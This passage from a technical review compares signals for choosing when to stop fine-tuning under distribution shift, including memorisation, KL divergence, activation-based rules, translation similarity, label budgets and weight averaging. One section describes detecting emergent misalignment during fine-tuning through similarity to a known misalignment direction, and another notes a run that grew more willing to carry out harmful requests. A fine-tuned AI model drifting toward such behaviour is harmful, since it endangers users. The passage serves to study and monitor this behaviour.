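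The results are some evidence that the Fisher trace can be used to decide when to end an intervention, but not that low sharpness identifies a good checkpoint. In networks trained from scratch, gradual unfreezing raised both early sharpness and target accuracy. Liu and Gurevych write that neither measure may predict target accuracy directly, and cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), who found that sharpness at the end of training does not reliably predict it. Liu and Gurevych still used source data to select the final model in all their runs.

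### The length of the model's answers

For language models, answer length is a signal that can be read without computing gradients. In Ren and colleagues' runs on long solutions, the models' answers grew longer as accuracy dipped, were longest around the low point, and became shorter as accuracy recovered. This happened on both the source and target tests. When the team trained with a high constant learning rate for 16 epochs, answers lengthened again as accuracy fell. The smaller models, which gained little from the training, kept writing long answers until the end.

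Ren and colleagues searched the programming and science answers for phrases that signal checking, backtracking or a change of strategy, to see what the extra length contained. Early in training, the models often tried unproductive approaches. As they recovered, their correct answers contained more checking, and later they reached the right answer with less exploration.

If answers are still getting longer early in a training run on long solutions, the model has probably copied the form of the reasoning but not yet learned to use it, which an engineer could take as a reason not to stop yet. Ren and colleagues call length a "coarse diagnostic" and do not turn it into a stopping rule.

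Answer length is less useful for deciding when to stop. Once answers have settled at a moderate length, it does not distinguish the sixth epoch from the eighth. The late increase in length came with a fall in source accuracy, so source validation would have revealed the same problem. In the default run, answers became shorter while the model became more likely to carry out harmful requests.

### How much of the training data the model has memorised

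In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) propose adding epochs until the model has memorised its training examples, as measured by token accuracy. This is the share of tokens in 200 training examples that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. They fine-tuned base language models on long worked solutions to a mixture of mathematics, programming and general requests. Performance on competition mathematics and graduate-level science rose until token accuracy approached 100%, then stopped improving.

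Every run in the table had 51,200 weight updates, each on a single example, so a run with twice as many epochs used half as many examples. Test accuracy is the average over two years of the AIME competition and the GPQA science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Epochs | Olmo3-7B: tokens | Olmo3-7B: tests | Qwen3-8B: tokens | Qwen3-8B: tests | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Qwen3-4B: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
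| 4 | 84.1 | 27.6 | 84.2 | 25.4 | 88.5 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 36.5 | 91.6 | 33.4 | 96.1 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 98.0 | 38.5 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 99.9 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 100.0 | 12.4 |

The rule works well for Olmo3-7B, and training past the stopping point lowers its accuracy by almost nothing. For the two Qwen models, complete memorisation is too late to stop, because accuracy peaked when they predicted 96% to 98% of the tokens correctly. Stopping at 100% would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for the 8B model and 6.2 for the 4B model. A threshold of 96% would have chosen the best or nearly the best run for all three models, but this threshold comes from these results and would need testing on new ones.

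The table also does not show what happens as a single run continues, because Kopiczko and colleagues trained a separate model for each entry, with its own learning-rate schedule. They used fewer different examples when training for more epochs, so the decline in the Qwen models could come from too much repetition, too few examples or both.

Part of the gain came from finishing more answers. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. Validation loss was misleading here too, because it rose while test performance improved. Ferraz and colleagues saw the same pattern with their household agents.

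Training until the model has memorised the examples makes sense when the target domain requires the skill those examples teach. The mathematics and science tests require it, and the training mixture includes mathematics. Memorising a card game's old rule would presumably not help with a new rule.

### Distance from the starting model

Conversely, training may take a model too far from a good starting point. If the pretrained model can already do the target task, an engineer might limit how much the model changes, but it is hard to choose a measure of change that predicts a loss of accuracy on the target.

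Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the size of the weight changes, the number of weights changed and the rank of the gradients did not consistently predict how much a model forgot. A difference in outputs did. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the starting model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π give to each possible answer y:

KL = Σ π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y) / π(y)).

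The divergence is zero when the starting and fine-tuned models agree. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and fine-tuning shifts this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over inputs from the new task, so measuring it requires no examples of the abilities the model might lose.

They studied it most closely in a small network trained to label pictures of digits and clothes, then fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of answers were equally accurate. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much accuracy the network lost on clothes. When they built training labels that solved the task with the smallest possible divergence, the network forgot less than with any other method they tried. Because they changed the divergence deliberately, this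 result is stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

The divergence explained 71% of the variation for a language model with three billion weights, fine-tuned on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation. When it compared two forms of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger divergence did not always cause more forgetting. The study estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, so measurement noise may partly explain the weaker link.

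Neither study tested a stopping rule. The language-model results in *RL's Razor* compare models trained with different settings, not successive checkpoints of one run. A divergence that keeps growing has no peak to stop at, so an engineer would have to choose a limit based on how much loss of old abilities is acceptable. A limit of zero, meaning no training, would best preserve the old abilities, but any tight limit could prevent most of the improvement on a target that the starting model handles badly, such as competition-style science questions for a base model.

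### Rotation of singular vectors

Jin and colleagues looked for the change inside the weight matrices. Any matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions called singular vectors, and Σ contains their strengths, called singular values. They compared the card-game checkpoint that had the best target accuracy with the last checkpoint. The singular values had changed by at most 0.005, while the singular vectors had rotated.

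In restoration experiments, parts of the earlier checkpoint were put back into the final model. Restoring the singular values made almost no difference. Restoring the singular vectors in the first 10 and last 5 layers of LLaMA brought back target accuracy, while restoring them in the first 30 layers sharply reduced source accuracy. Qwen's target accuracy changed much less, but Qwen had lost only 2.6 points, so there was little to recover.

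These experiments are weaker evidence for rotation than they may appear. If the singular values hardly change, a matrix with the old vectors and the new values is almost the old matrix. Restoring all the vectors therefore nearly restores the earlier checkpoint, which would recover target accuracy whatever caused the fall. The partial restorations are more informative because they indicate which layers matter.

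Jin and colleagues also tried to prevent the rotation by removing the part of each update that acts along the leading directions. Target accuracy was higher than in the comparison run at nine of 12 checkpoints, equal at one and lower at two. By the end, the model solved 18 of the 234 target problems, compared with 11 in the comparison run. But its accuracy had still fallen from 17.1% to 7.7%, although the leading 256 directions in V had not measurably rotated. Monitoring the rotation of those directions would therefore not have detected the decline.

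No version of this signal provides a stopping rule. The restoration experiments require the best target checkpoint, which Jin and colleagues found using target labels. They also give no angle at which training should end. In the limitations section, they describe the link as strong but not a complete causal account, and they list drifting representations and optimisation noise among the other possible influences.

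### Similarity to a known misalignment direction

A more specific signal compares the weight changes in a run with a direction already associated with bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Fierro and Roger (2025), who used it to detect emergent misalignment during fine-tuning without asking the model any questions. If Δw is the change in the weights since the start of fine-tuning and d is the misalignment direction, the signal is their cosine similarity:

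similarity = (Δw · d) / (‖Δw‖ ‖d‖).

A value near zero means the update is unrelated to the known direction, and a rising value means the model is moving towards it. This solves part of the problem with measuring distance alone, since a model can change a great deal in a harmless direction. It also avoids the argument about two targets, because the direction d adds outside information about the failure the engineer wants to prevent.

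Tracking a direction for misalignment does not detect lost accuracy in Japanese or on a new species, and it might miss a form of misalignment that changes the weights differently. A direction found on one harmful task may also apply to others. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arturi and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks changed the weights within a shared subspace.

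That finding comes from models with seven or eight billion weights, and Fierro and Roger's evidence comes only from models with seven billion. These are all far smaller than the models in which insecure code consistently caused misalignment. Nobody has yet shown that the signal works in models that large, or that using it leads to better checkpoints than testing the model's behavior directly. Its main advantage would be that it takes less computation, since the similarity can be calculated at every checkpoint without generating and scoring hundreds of answers.

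## Stopping signals that use examples from the target or another domain

Examples from the target domain, like a known misalignment direction, provide information that source data alone cannot. Unlabelled examples are often free. For instance, a company that trains a road-sign detector in North America and ships its cars abroad will have foreign footage long before anyone labels it.

### Comparing activations on source and target inputs

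That example comes from *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping* (Guiroy, Pal and colleagues, 2022). The method uses activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute as they turn an input into an answer.

They tested it on few-shot classification. The network sees one labelled picture from each of five unfamiliar classes, then has to sort new pictures into those classes. Training used many small tasks of this kind from one dataset, such as bird photographs, and the target tasks came from another, such as handwritten characters. The stopping rule sees only the five pictures from a single target task, without their labels. It works as follows:

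1. Train until source validation accuracy peaks, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Run the target pictures and the source validation pictures through every checkpoint, and record the activations at every layer.
3. Reduce each layer's activations to four averages, giving a source curve and a target curve over training for each average.
4. For each pair of curves and each starting time t, compute the correlation ρ between the curves from t to the source peak. The divergence is −ρ multiplied by the length of that interval.
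5. Find the largest divergence anywhere in the network and keep the checkpoint where its interval begins.

If z_i is the activation of feature i and E is the mean over the inputs, the four averages are

- m₁ = average of E[z_i] over all features
- m₂ = average of E[z_i]² over all features
- m₃ = average of E[z_i²] over all features
- m₄ = average of E[z_i z_j] over all pairs of different features.

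Combinations of these describe familiar properties. For example, m₃ − m₂ is the average variance of a feature.

Suppose source accuracy peaks at epoch 100. At one layer, the two curves have a correlation of −0.8 between epochs 40 and 100, so the divergence is 0.8 × 60 = 48. Between epochs 60 and 100 the correlation is −0.95, but the divergence is lower, at 0.95 × 40 = 38. If no other pair of curves exceeds 48, the rule selects epoch 40. If the curves never move in opposite directions, it selects epoch 100, as source validation would. The rule depends on when source accuracy peaks, so it can only choose among checkpoints that already exist and saves no training time.

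The table shows average target accuracy for a four-layer network and three methods of few-shot training.

| Training method | Source validation (%) | Activation rule (%) | Oracle (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 39.01 | 40.51 | 41.11 | 71 |
| Prototypical Networks | 36.87 | 37.35 | 38.13 | 38 |
| Matching Networks | 41.78 | 42.09 | 43.19 | 22 |

Overall, the rule closed 47.8% of the gap between source validation and the oracle. It closed 69.2% where source validation reached less than 95% of the oracle's accuracy, and 14.5% elsewhere. The absolute differences were modest, with an average gain of about 0.8 points out of a possible 1.6. For an 18-layer network trained on everyday photographs and tested on handwritten characters, the gains were larger, at 3.0, 1.1 and 5.6 points with the three methods.

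Guiroy and colleagues also tried a more obvious use of the five pictures. Each comes from a different class, so the labels could be assigned in any order. They trained a new final layer on the labeled pictures and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. With MAML, this widened the gap by 54.1% on average. With only five pictures, a network's inner layers apparently provide more information about it than its outputs do.

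The divergence was strongest in the first layer when a network trained on birds was applied to handwritten characters, and in the fourth when the source was quick sketches. An engineer therefore has to search all the layers rather than monitor a fixed one.

### Neural Coherence in larger networks

This search worked poorly in networks with hundreds of layers, where many layers can diverge at once. Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Coherence*, generalized the rule and changed it in two ways. The new version looks for a time that separates a period when the source and target curves move together from a later one when they move apart. If training lasts until time T and c is the correlation between two curves over an interval, it maximises

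(t/T) × c(0, t) − (1 − t/T) × c(t, T).

It then sets the final stopping time by averaging each layer's best time, weighted by how strongly that layer diverges. If the best times for three layers are epochs 100, 120 and 290, with divergence strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rule stops at epoch 60 + 36 + 29 = 125.

The few-shot results in the 2025 paper are the same as those from 2022, so they don't count as a second confirmation. The new evidence comes mainly from ConvNeXt-Large, an image network with about 200 million weights, trained on ImageNet. Guiroy and colleagues tested its checkpoints directly on four targets. The other four targets have different classes from ImageNet, so they first trained a new final layer on the target. The stopping rule used five unlabelled target images in every case.

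| Target | Source validation (%) | Neural Coherence (%) | Oracle (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet Sketch | 35.75 | 36.34 | 37.72 | 30 |
| ImageNet-R | 34.08 | 34.32 | 35.32 | 19 |
| Food-101 | 41.72 | 43.80 | 44.45 | 76 |
| iNaturalist | 19.46 | 21.13 | 21.40 | 86 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.58 | 14.45 | 14.58 | no gap |
| ObjectNet | 36.55 | 36.51 | 36.55 | no gap |
| PlantNet-300K | 35.08 | 35.08 | 35.08 | no gap |
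| EuroSAT | 74.87 | 74.53 | 74.87 | no gap |

The shares follow from the accuracies in the table, and the paper reports 82% for iNaturalist. The last four rows matter as much as the first four because a rule that simply stopped earlier than source validation would have lost accuracy there, while this rule lost at most 0.34 points.

The 2022 rule, by contrast, did worse than source validation on all eight targets, falling to 63.47% on EuroSAT. The weighting across layers therefore turned a harmful rule into a useful one. But all eight tests used the same network design and source dataset, and the weighting was designed in response to problems seen in deep networks like this one. A test on a language model would be more informative than one on another image target.

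Neural Coherence also chose better checkpoints with a single unlabelled picture than a rule that picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 20 labelled ones. This is less surprising than it may seem, because at 37% accuracy a score on 20 pictures has a standard error of about 11 points, so the labelled rule was choosing almost at random among many checkpoints. Neural Coherence also used the whole source validation set, and it selects a checkpoint near the end of the run when the layers show little divergence.

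### Runs that dip, recover or peak late

Guiroy and colleagues assume that target loss falls to a single minimum and then rises, and that this minimum comes no later than the source minimum. Some of the runs described earlier break one assumption or the other.

In the regression example with an irrelevant feature, target error rises early and falls below its starting value only after about t = 8, while source error falls throughout. This dip in performance makes the 2022 rule's choice depend on when training ends, even under the generous assumption that some layer's averages follow the two errors exactly. If training ends at t = 5, the correlation over the run is −0.83 and the rule keeps the starting weights. This is close to the best choice among the existing checkpoints, but it wrongly suggests that training should have stopped at once. If training continues to t = 20, the correlation is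 about 0.24 and the rule correctly keeps the last checkpoint.

A dip is even less of a problem when source performance dips too, as it did in Ren and colleagues' run on long mathematical solutions, because curves that fall and recover together are positively correlated.

A long decline in target accuracy followed by a sudden jump could mislead the rule. Suppose source accuracy rises steadily over ten checkpoints, while target accuracy falls from 60% to 36% in steps of 3 points and then jumps to 65% at the last checkpoint. The correlation over the run is −0.40, and the rule keeps the first checkpoint instead of the last.

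Late peaks are the more serious problem because the 2022 rule searches only checkpoints up to the source peak. On the COGS language task, source accuracy reached 100% while target accuracy still had a long way to rise. The rule could at best match source validation in such a run.

### Why confidence fails

Confidence is easier to measure than activations at every layer. A classifier assigns each class a probability, and the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ p ln p, is low when one class gets nearly all of the probability. With two classes, a 90% to 10% split has an entropy of 0.33 and a 99% to 1% split has 0.06. Average entropy on target inputs can be computed without labels, but it is not a good stopping signal because networks can be confident when they are wrong.

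Reith, Franzen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SelfAdapt*, using Cellpose, a network that outlines cells in microscope images. They adapted it to new kinds of image by training it on its own averaged predictions, without human labels. In the run they examined closely, confidence rose steadily throughout, even after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Disagreement between predictions for rotated or flipped copies of an image did not reveal the peak either.

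Training of this kind rewards agreement with the network's own predictions, right or wrong, so confidence almost always rises. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) studied the extreme case, in which training directly lowers entropy on the test images. Accuracy rises at first because the network's internal representations of those images move close to those of its training images. After many steps they move far away, and accuracy falls. Training minimises entropy throughout, so the entropy level cannot show when accuracy stops improving.

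Press and colleagues put these movements to better use by estimating a network's accuracy on an unlabelled dataset. Their average error over 23 datasets was 5.75 percentage points, the best result at the time. Such estimates are useful for judging whether a network works at all on new data, but their error is larger than many of the selection gaps reported so far.

Reith and colleagues monitored how much the network had changed from its starting point on target images, rather than its confidence. One signal is the share of cells the original network found that the current one misses, and training stops when this share reaches 5%. The other is the average distance between the original and current networks' internal representations of the same image, with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and outlining cells correctly.

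| Images and starting network | Before | Missed-cell rule | Distance rule | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TissueNet nuclei, general | 0.603 | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| TissueNet cells, general | 0.324 | 0.394 | 0.391 | 0.395 |
| LiveCell, general | 0.415 | 0.480 | 0.503 | 0.538 |
| TissueNet cells, already fine-tuned | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.755 | 0.763 |
| LiveCell, already fine-tuned | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.705 |

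The team chose the thresholds using a run on TissueNet nuclei in which it could see the true performance, so the first row is not a fair test, but the other rows are. On LiveCell, the distance rule captured 72% of the possible gain for the general network, and the missed-cell rule captured 53%. On TissueNet cells, where the network had already been fine-tuned with labels, the possible gain was small, and the distance rule captured only 38% of it and the missed-cell rule only 15%.

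Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, both signals keep growing during training, so the stopping point depends on the chosen threshold. The right threshold may differ between datasets.

### Other scores for unlabelled target data

Engineers who have unlabelled target examples often train on them alongside labelled source examples, which is called unsupervised domain adaptation. Researchers have proposed many scores for choosing a checkpoint in this setting. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared them on a million checkpoints from ten training algorithms and 31 pairs of image domains.

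Plain source accuracy had the best average performance for six of the ten algorithms and on two of the four groups of datasets. A score that rewards predictions for being both confident and varied did best on the other two groups, where source accuracy did poorly.

Entropy was again unreliable. A network that confidently puts every image into one class gets the best possible entropy score, even though its accuracy is terrible. A signal can also separate bad checkpoints from decent ones and still be useless for choosing the best. For networks trained on photographs and tested on art, the rank correlation between entropy scores and accuracy was 0.85, but checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had about the same score. When Musgrave and colleagues gave more weight to the checkpoints with high scores or high accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.25.

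Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, built a score that guards against such a collapse:

transfer score = −U + H + |M| / ln K.

U measures how unevenly the final layer divides the space between the K classes, and H measures how clearly the target examples form clusters. M is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. With two classes, M is 0 if the network confidently puts every example in one class, and reaches its maximum, ln 2, if it confidently puts half the examples in each.

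In a preliminary experiment, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with target accuracy. Two standard measures of the distance between source and target features had correlations of 0.75 and 0.65 in absolute value, which Yang and colleagues considered too weak for choosing a model. Their rule finds the first three-epoch window in which the score varies by less than 1% of its mean, then selects the highest-scoring epoch in that window. They acknowledge that this may miss the best checkpoint. A temporary plateau could also end the search too soon, as it can with patience rules.

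Combining several imperfect scores seems to help. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, let each of a set of scores nominate one checkpoint from every training algorithm. They averaged the nominees' predictions for each unlabelled scan, then kept the single checkpoint that agreed most with this average. Over seven changes of hospital dataset, in brain scans and chest X-rays, the results were:

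| Selection rule | Average target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Loss on source data | 80.7 |
| Best single label-free score | 81.5 |
| Agreement with the nominees | 84.5 |
| Oracle | 90.8 |

The agreement rule resembles the one Chang and colleagues used for language models, but the candidates here came from different algorithms and settings as well as different points in training, so a good choice could help more. Much of the remaining gap to the oracle may be impossible to close, because luck must have inflated the oracle's result. The oracle selected the highest of more than a thousand scores, and some of the brain-scan datasets contain only a few hundred people.

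### When the labels change but the inputs do not

All the signals so far depend on target inputs differing from source inputs in ways the network can detect, but the two domains may differ only in their correct answers. In the card game, a king looks the same whether it counts as 10 or 13, so unlabelled examples cannot show which rule applies.

*What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) describes this problem in a real dataset, LOLv2-Real, a popular benchmark for brightening photographs taken in low light. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the output gets closer to a reference photograph. The reference photographs are darker in the test set than in the training set, but the measured properties of the inputs show no comparable shift.

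In both training runs on this dataset, the checkpoint at 2,000 iterations had the highest test score. Its pictures were still too dark compared with the training references, but this happened to bring them closer to the test references, which were darker. The checkpoints selected by source validation came later and scored 0.92 and 2.03 decibels lower on the test set. On an older version of the benchmark without this shift in brightness, the difference was at most 0.16 decibels. The experiment covered only one network design and five runs, so it shows that the problem exists but does not establish how common it is.

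### Translated sentences as a guide

For language models, translations can be easier to find than labelled examples. Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, to complete stories and write summaries in English, then tested it in other languages. The cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation, averaged over 512 sentences, rose during fine-tuning.

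Whether similar representations across languages help depends on the task. A classifier should give a sentence and its translation the same label, so similarity helps. A model that writes text has to produce different words in each language. If the two representations are identical, they don't indicate which language to use, and the model may summarise a Chinese article in English. Similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 and 0.91 with performance on two classification tasks, but between −0.33 and −0.39 on three writing tasks.

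For writing tasks, Li and Murray therefore kept the checkpoint with the lowest similarity. The table shows ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between generated text and a reference.

| Task and language | English validation | Lowest similarity | Target-language validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Spanish | 23.5 | 25.3 | 25.4 |
| Summaries, German | 19.8 | 21.2 | 21.9 |
| Summaries, French | 22.4 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
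| Summaries, Chinese | 22.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Stories, Spanish | 28.9 | 30.8 | 31.2 |
| Stories, German | 27.8 | 30.3 | 30.5 |
| Stories, French | 28.9 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Stories, Chinese | 20.3 | 26.4 | 28.1 |

The average gain was 2.4 points for summaries (74% of the gain possible with labelled target-language data) and 4.3 points for stories (88%). These gains are among the largest from any label-free signal.

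However, if similarity rises throughout fine-tuning, the checkpoint with the lowest similarity will often be one of the first. Always keeping the first checkpoint might work nearly as well, but the study doesn't compare the two rules. Also, because the sign changes between tasks, using the rule for writing tasks on classification would select the checkpoints that transfer worst.

### A few labels, or labels from another domain

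Labels from the target solve the problem directly, if there are enough of them. Chen and Ritter (2020), in *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared several ways of spending a small labelling budget. They fine-tuned 240 copies of multilingual BERT on English for each task, with different random seeds, learning rates and numbers of epochs, and used 60 of them as the candidates. These are separate models, not checkpoints from one run, but the selection problem is much the same. The rules were:

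- **Pivot language.** Choose the model that does best on labelled data in the available language most similar to the target.
- **Learned selector.** Train a small network to rank models. Its input is a model's average internal representation of unlabelled text, usually with a description of the language. It learns from languages where the true ranking is known, then ranks the candidates for the target.
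- **100 target sentences.** Choose the model that does best on 100 labelled sentences in the target language.
- **Full target validation.** Do the same with all the labelled validation sentences, from 100 to about 7,000 depending on the task and language.

The table gives the average gain over English validation in points, calculated from the scores for individual languages.

| Task | Target languages | Pivot language | Learned selector | 100 target sentences | Full target validation |
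|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 15 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Question answering | 6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Relations between names | 2 | −0.6 | 3.3 | −0.5 | 3.6 |
| Roles in events | 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Names, larger languages | 4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| Names, small languages | 8 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

In the larger languages, a hundred labelled sentences helped checkpoint selection little and sometimes made it worse. For German names, they selected a model that scored 3.2 points lower than the one selected by English validation. Chen and Ritter suggest that 100 examples may not cover all 18 labels in the relation task, because most examples contain no relation.

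The candidates differed more for small languages such as Maori and Quechua. In Maori, the score rose from 28.2 to 55.6. The average gain for small languages was 7.1 points, but it would be 4.2 without Maori. The last two columns agree for these languages because their full validation sets contain only 100 sentences.

The learned selector performed almost as well as full target validation on most tasks, but Chen and Ritter trained it on 120 fine-tuned models and labelled data in several other languages. That much work could be worthwhile for a company that adapts the same model to dozens of languages, but hardly for one fine-tuning run.

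The pivot results show that it is risky to choose a third domain for stopping just because it, like the target, differs from the source, because accuracy can peak at very different times on different targets. In few-shot experiments, Guiroy and colleagues fixed the source dataset and recorded when accuracy peaked on each of several targets. The standard deviation of these peak times was 39% of the time to the source peak with MAML, 30% with Prototypical Networks and 21% with Matching Networks. If source accuracy peaks at epoch 100, two targets could easily peak 40 epochs apart. Stopping on another dataset sometimes beat source validation, but the results depended heavily on the dataset. Activation-based stopping had the better average for two of the three training methods.

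### How many labels it takes to find a peak

Simple arithmetic explains why 100 labels so often fail. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of one checkpoint's score on 100 items is 4.6 points. Comparing two checkpoints on the same items is more precise than this suggests, because only d matters, the share of items that exactly one of them gets right. If their true accuracies differ by Δ, the standard error of the measured difference is

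√((d − Δ²)/n).

With 100 items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two nearly equal checkpoints is 6.5 points if their errors are independent (d = 0.42). It falls to 4.5 points if the checkpoints disagree on 20% of the items, and to 3.2 points if they disagree on 10%.

To pick the better of two checkpoints 95% of the time, the true difference has to be about 1.64 standard errors, so the number of labels needed is

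n = 2.7 × (d − Δ²)/Δ².

The next table applies this formula to differences of the sizes reported in earlier experiments. It shows the labels needed for just two checkpoints.

| True difference (points) | Example of that size | Labels if d = 0.20 | Labels if d = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | CLIP on ImageNet-A, before and after fine-tuning | 35 | 75 |
| 8.5 | LLaMA in the card game, peak to end | 70 | 155 |
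| 4.7 | CLIP, average of five targets | 240 | 510 |
| 3.3 | Largest loss from source validation in the main biology runs | 490 | 1,040 |
| 2.7 | ConvNeXt on Food-101, source validation to oracle | 740 | 1,560 |
| 1.0 | Roughly the most an oracle might gain in the runs by Chang and colleagues | 5,400 | 11,400 |

A hundred labels are therefore enough to detect a collapse but not a modest decline. With d = 0.20, they are enough to reliably pick the better of two checkpoints only when the two differ by at least 7 points. Most of the possible gains for the larger languages in Chen and Ritter were under 4 points.

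Finding the exact peak takes far more labels. In the card game, LLaMA's score at checkpoint 60 was 1.3 points below its peak at checkpoint 140. If that were the true difference and d were 0.20, telling the two checkpoints apart would take about 3,200 labels.

The number of labels needed also grows with the number of checkpoints compared. If one checkpoint is compared with 15 others that are all worse by Δ, a cautious calculation that allows for an unlucky result in any of the 15 comparisons requires 2.7 times as many labels as the table shows. With two others, the factor is 1.4. An engineer with a few hundred labels will therefore learn more by comparing three well-separated checkpoints, such as the starting model, an early checkpoint and the one chosen by source validation, than by scoring every checkpoint in the run.

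## Methods that make the stopping point matter less

Averaging the weights of the starting model and a later checkpoint gives a third model, which can be more accurate on the target domain than either. Other methods average many checkpoints from one run, hold part of the network near its early state, or add a second stage of training. All of these methods can reduce the damage from a badly chosen stopping point, but they also add new settings to choose.

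### Averaging the starting model and the fine-tuned one

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in the usual way, then combined the zero-shot weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − a) × θ₀ + a × θ₁.

WiSE-FT averages a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and the coefficient a sets the balance between them. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, a = 0.5 sets it to 0.4. The combined network is no larger or slower than the original.

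Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random weights produces a network that does no better than chance. WiSE-FT works because θ₁ was fine-tuned from θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. The table shows accuracy in percent for two CLIP networks, with the target figures averaged over the same five test sets as before.

| a | Large network: source | Large network: target | Smaller network: source | Smaller network: target |
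|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 74.9 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 81.3 | 53.8 |

With a = 0.5, the large network was more accurate than both its zero-shot and fine-tuned versions on ImageNet and on each of the five targets. WiSE-FT therefore raised target accuracy as well as effective robustness.

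Early stopping did not do as well as WiSE-FT. Wortsman and colleagues plotted source accuracy against target accuracy for the smaller network at many values of a, and compared this curve with networks from shorter runs, lower learning rates and earlier checkpoints. Those networks all fell below the curve, so WiSE-FT offered higher target accuracy for the same source accuracy. The size of the advantage is hard to state because the results are plotted without listed values.

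The only other methods to reach the curve also averaged weights. One keeps a moving average μ during fine-tuning, starting from μ₀ = θ₀ and updating it at every step:

μ_t = β × μ_{t−1} + (1 − β) × θ_t.

After T steps, the zero-shot weights make up β^T of the average, or 37% with β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps. This is a form of WiSE-FT in which the engineer chooses β instead of a.

### Choosing how much to average

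The exact value of a matters less than the choice between the two original networks. For both networks in the table, every value tested from 0.2 to 0.55 kept average target accuracy within a point of its best. The fully fine-tuned networks were 8.8 and 9.7 points below the best.

Choosing *a* by source validation still gives too high a value. The large network's source accuracy is highest for *a* between 0.6 and 0.7, where target accuracy is 1.4 to 2.5 points below its best. For the smaller network, the shortfall is 2.1 to 3.7 points.

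Wortsman and colleagues recommend a = 0.5 when an engineer knows nothing about the target. They based this default on results from their target test sets, not on source data. It also worked well on satellite images, where the zero-shot network was poor. Accuracy in the worst-scoring region rose from 46.0% after fine-tuning to 49.5% with a = 0.5, and no other value exceeded 49.7%.

On YTBB-Robust, a test built from video frames, the default of a = 0.5 was a poor choice. Training a new final layer lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 66.5%. The default raised it only to 89.7%, while the best value of a gave 96.0%.

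The engineer also has to decide which fine-tuned checkpoint to use as θ₁. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) used a = 0.5 in most experiments, but generally chose the fine-tuned checkpoint by source validation. WiSE-FT therefore makes the selection problem smaller and turns part of it into choosing a. Trying another value of a needs no further training, but finding the best one still requires target labels.

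### Why an average can beat both models

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that WiSE-FT correctly classifies many target images that both original networks get wrong. They think this happens because the two networks rely on different spurious features and so give different wrong answers.

Suppose that in the training photographs cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The networks now see a brown dog on grass. One network uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur. Their scores might be:

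| Network | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks are wrong, but their average is right because they agree only on the evidence from shape. This example averages scores rather than weights. Lin and colleagues analyse how the two kinds of averaging differ in a mathematical model where spurious features lose their link to the label at random.

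Averaging can also introduce errors. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the share of images that only the average classified correctly was larger than its overall accuracy gain over the better network, so the average must have misclassified some images that the better network got right.

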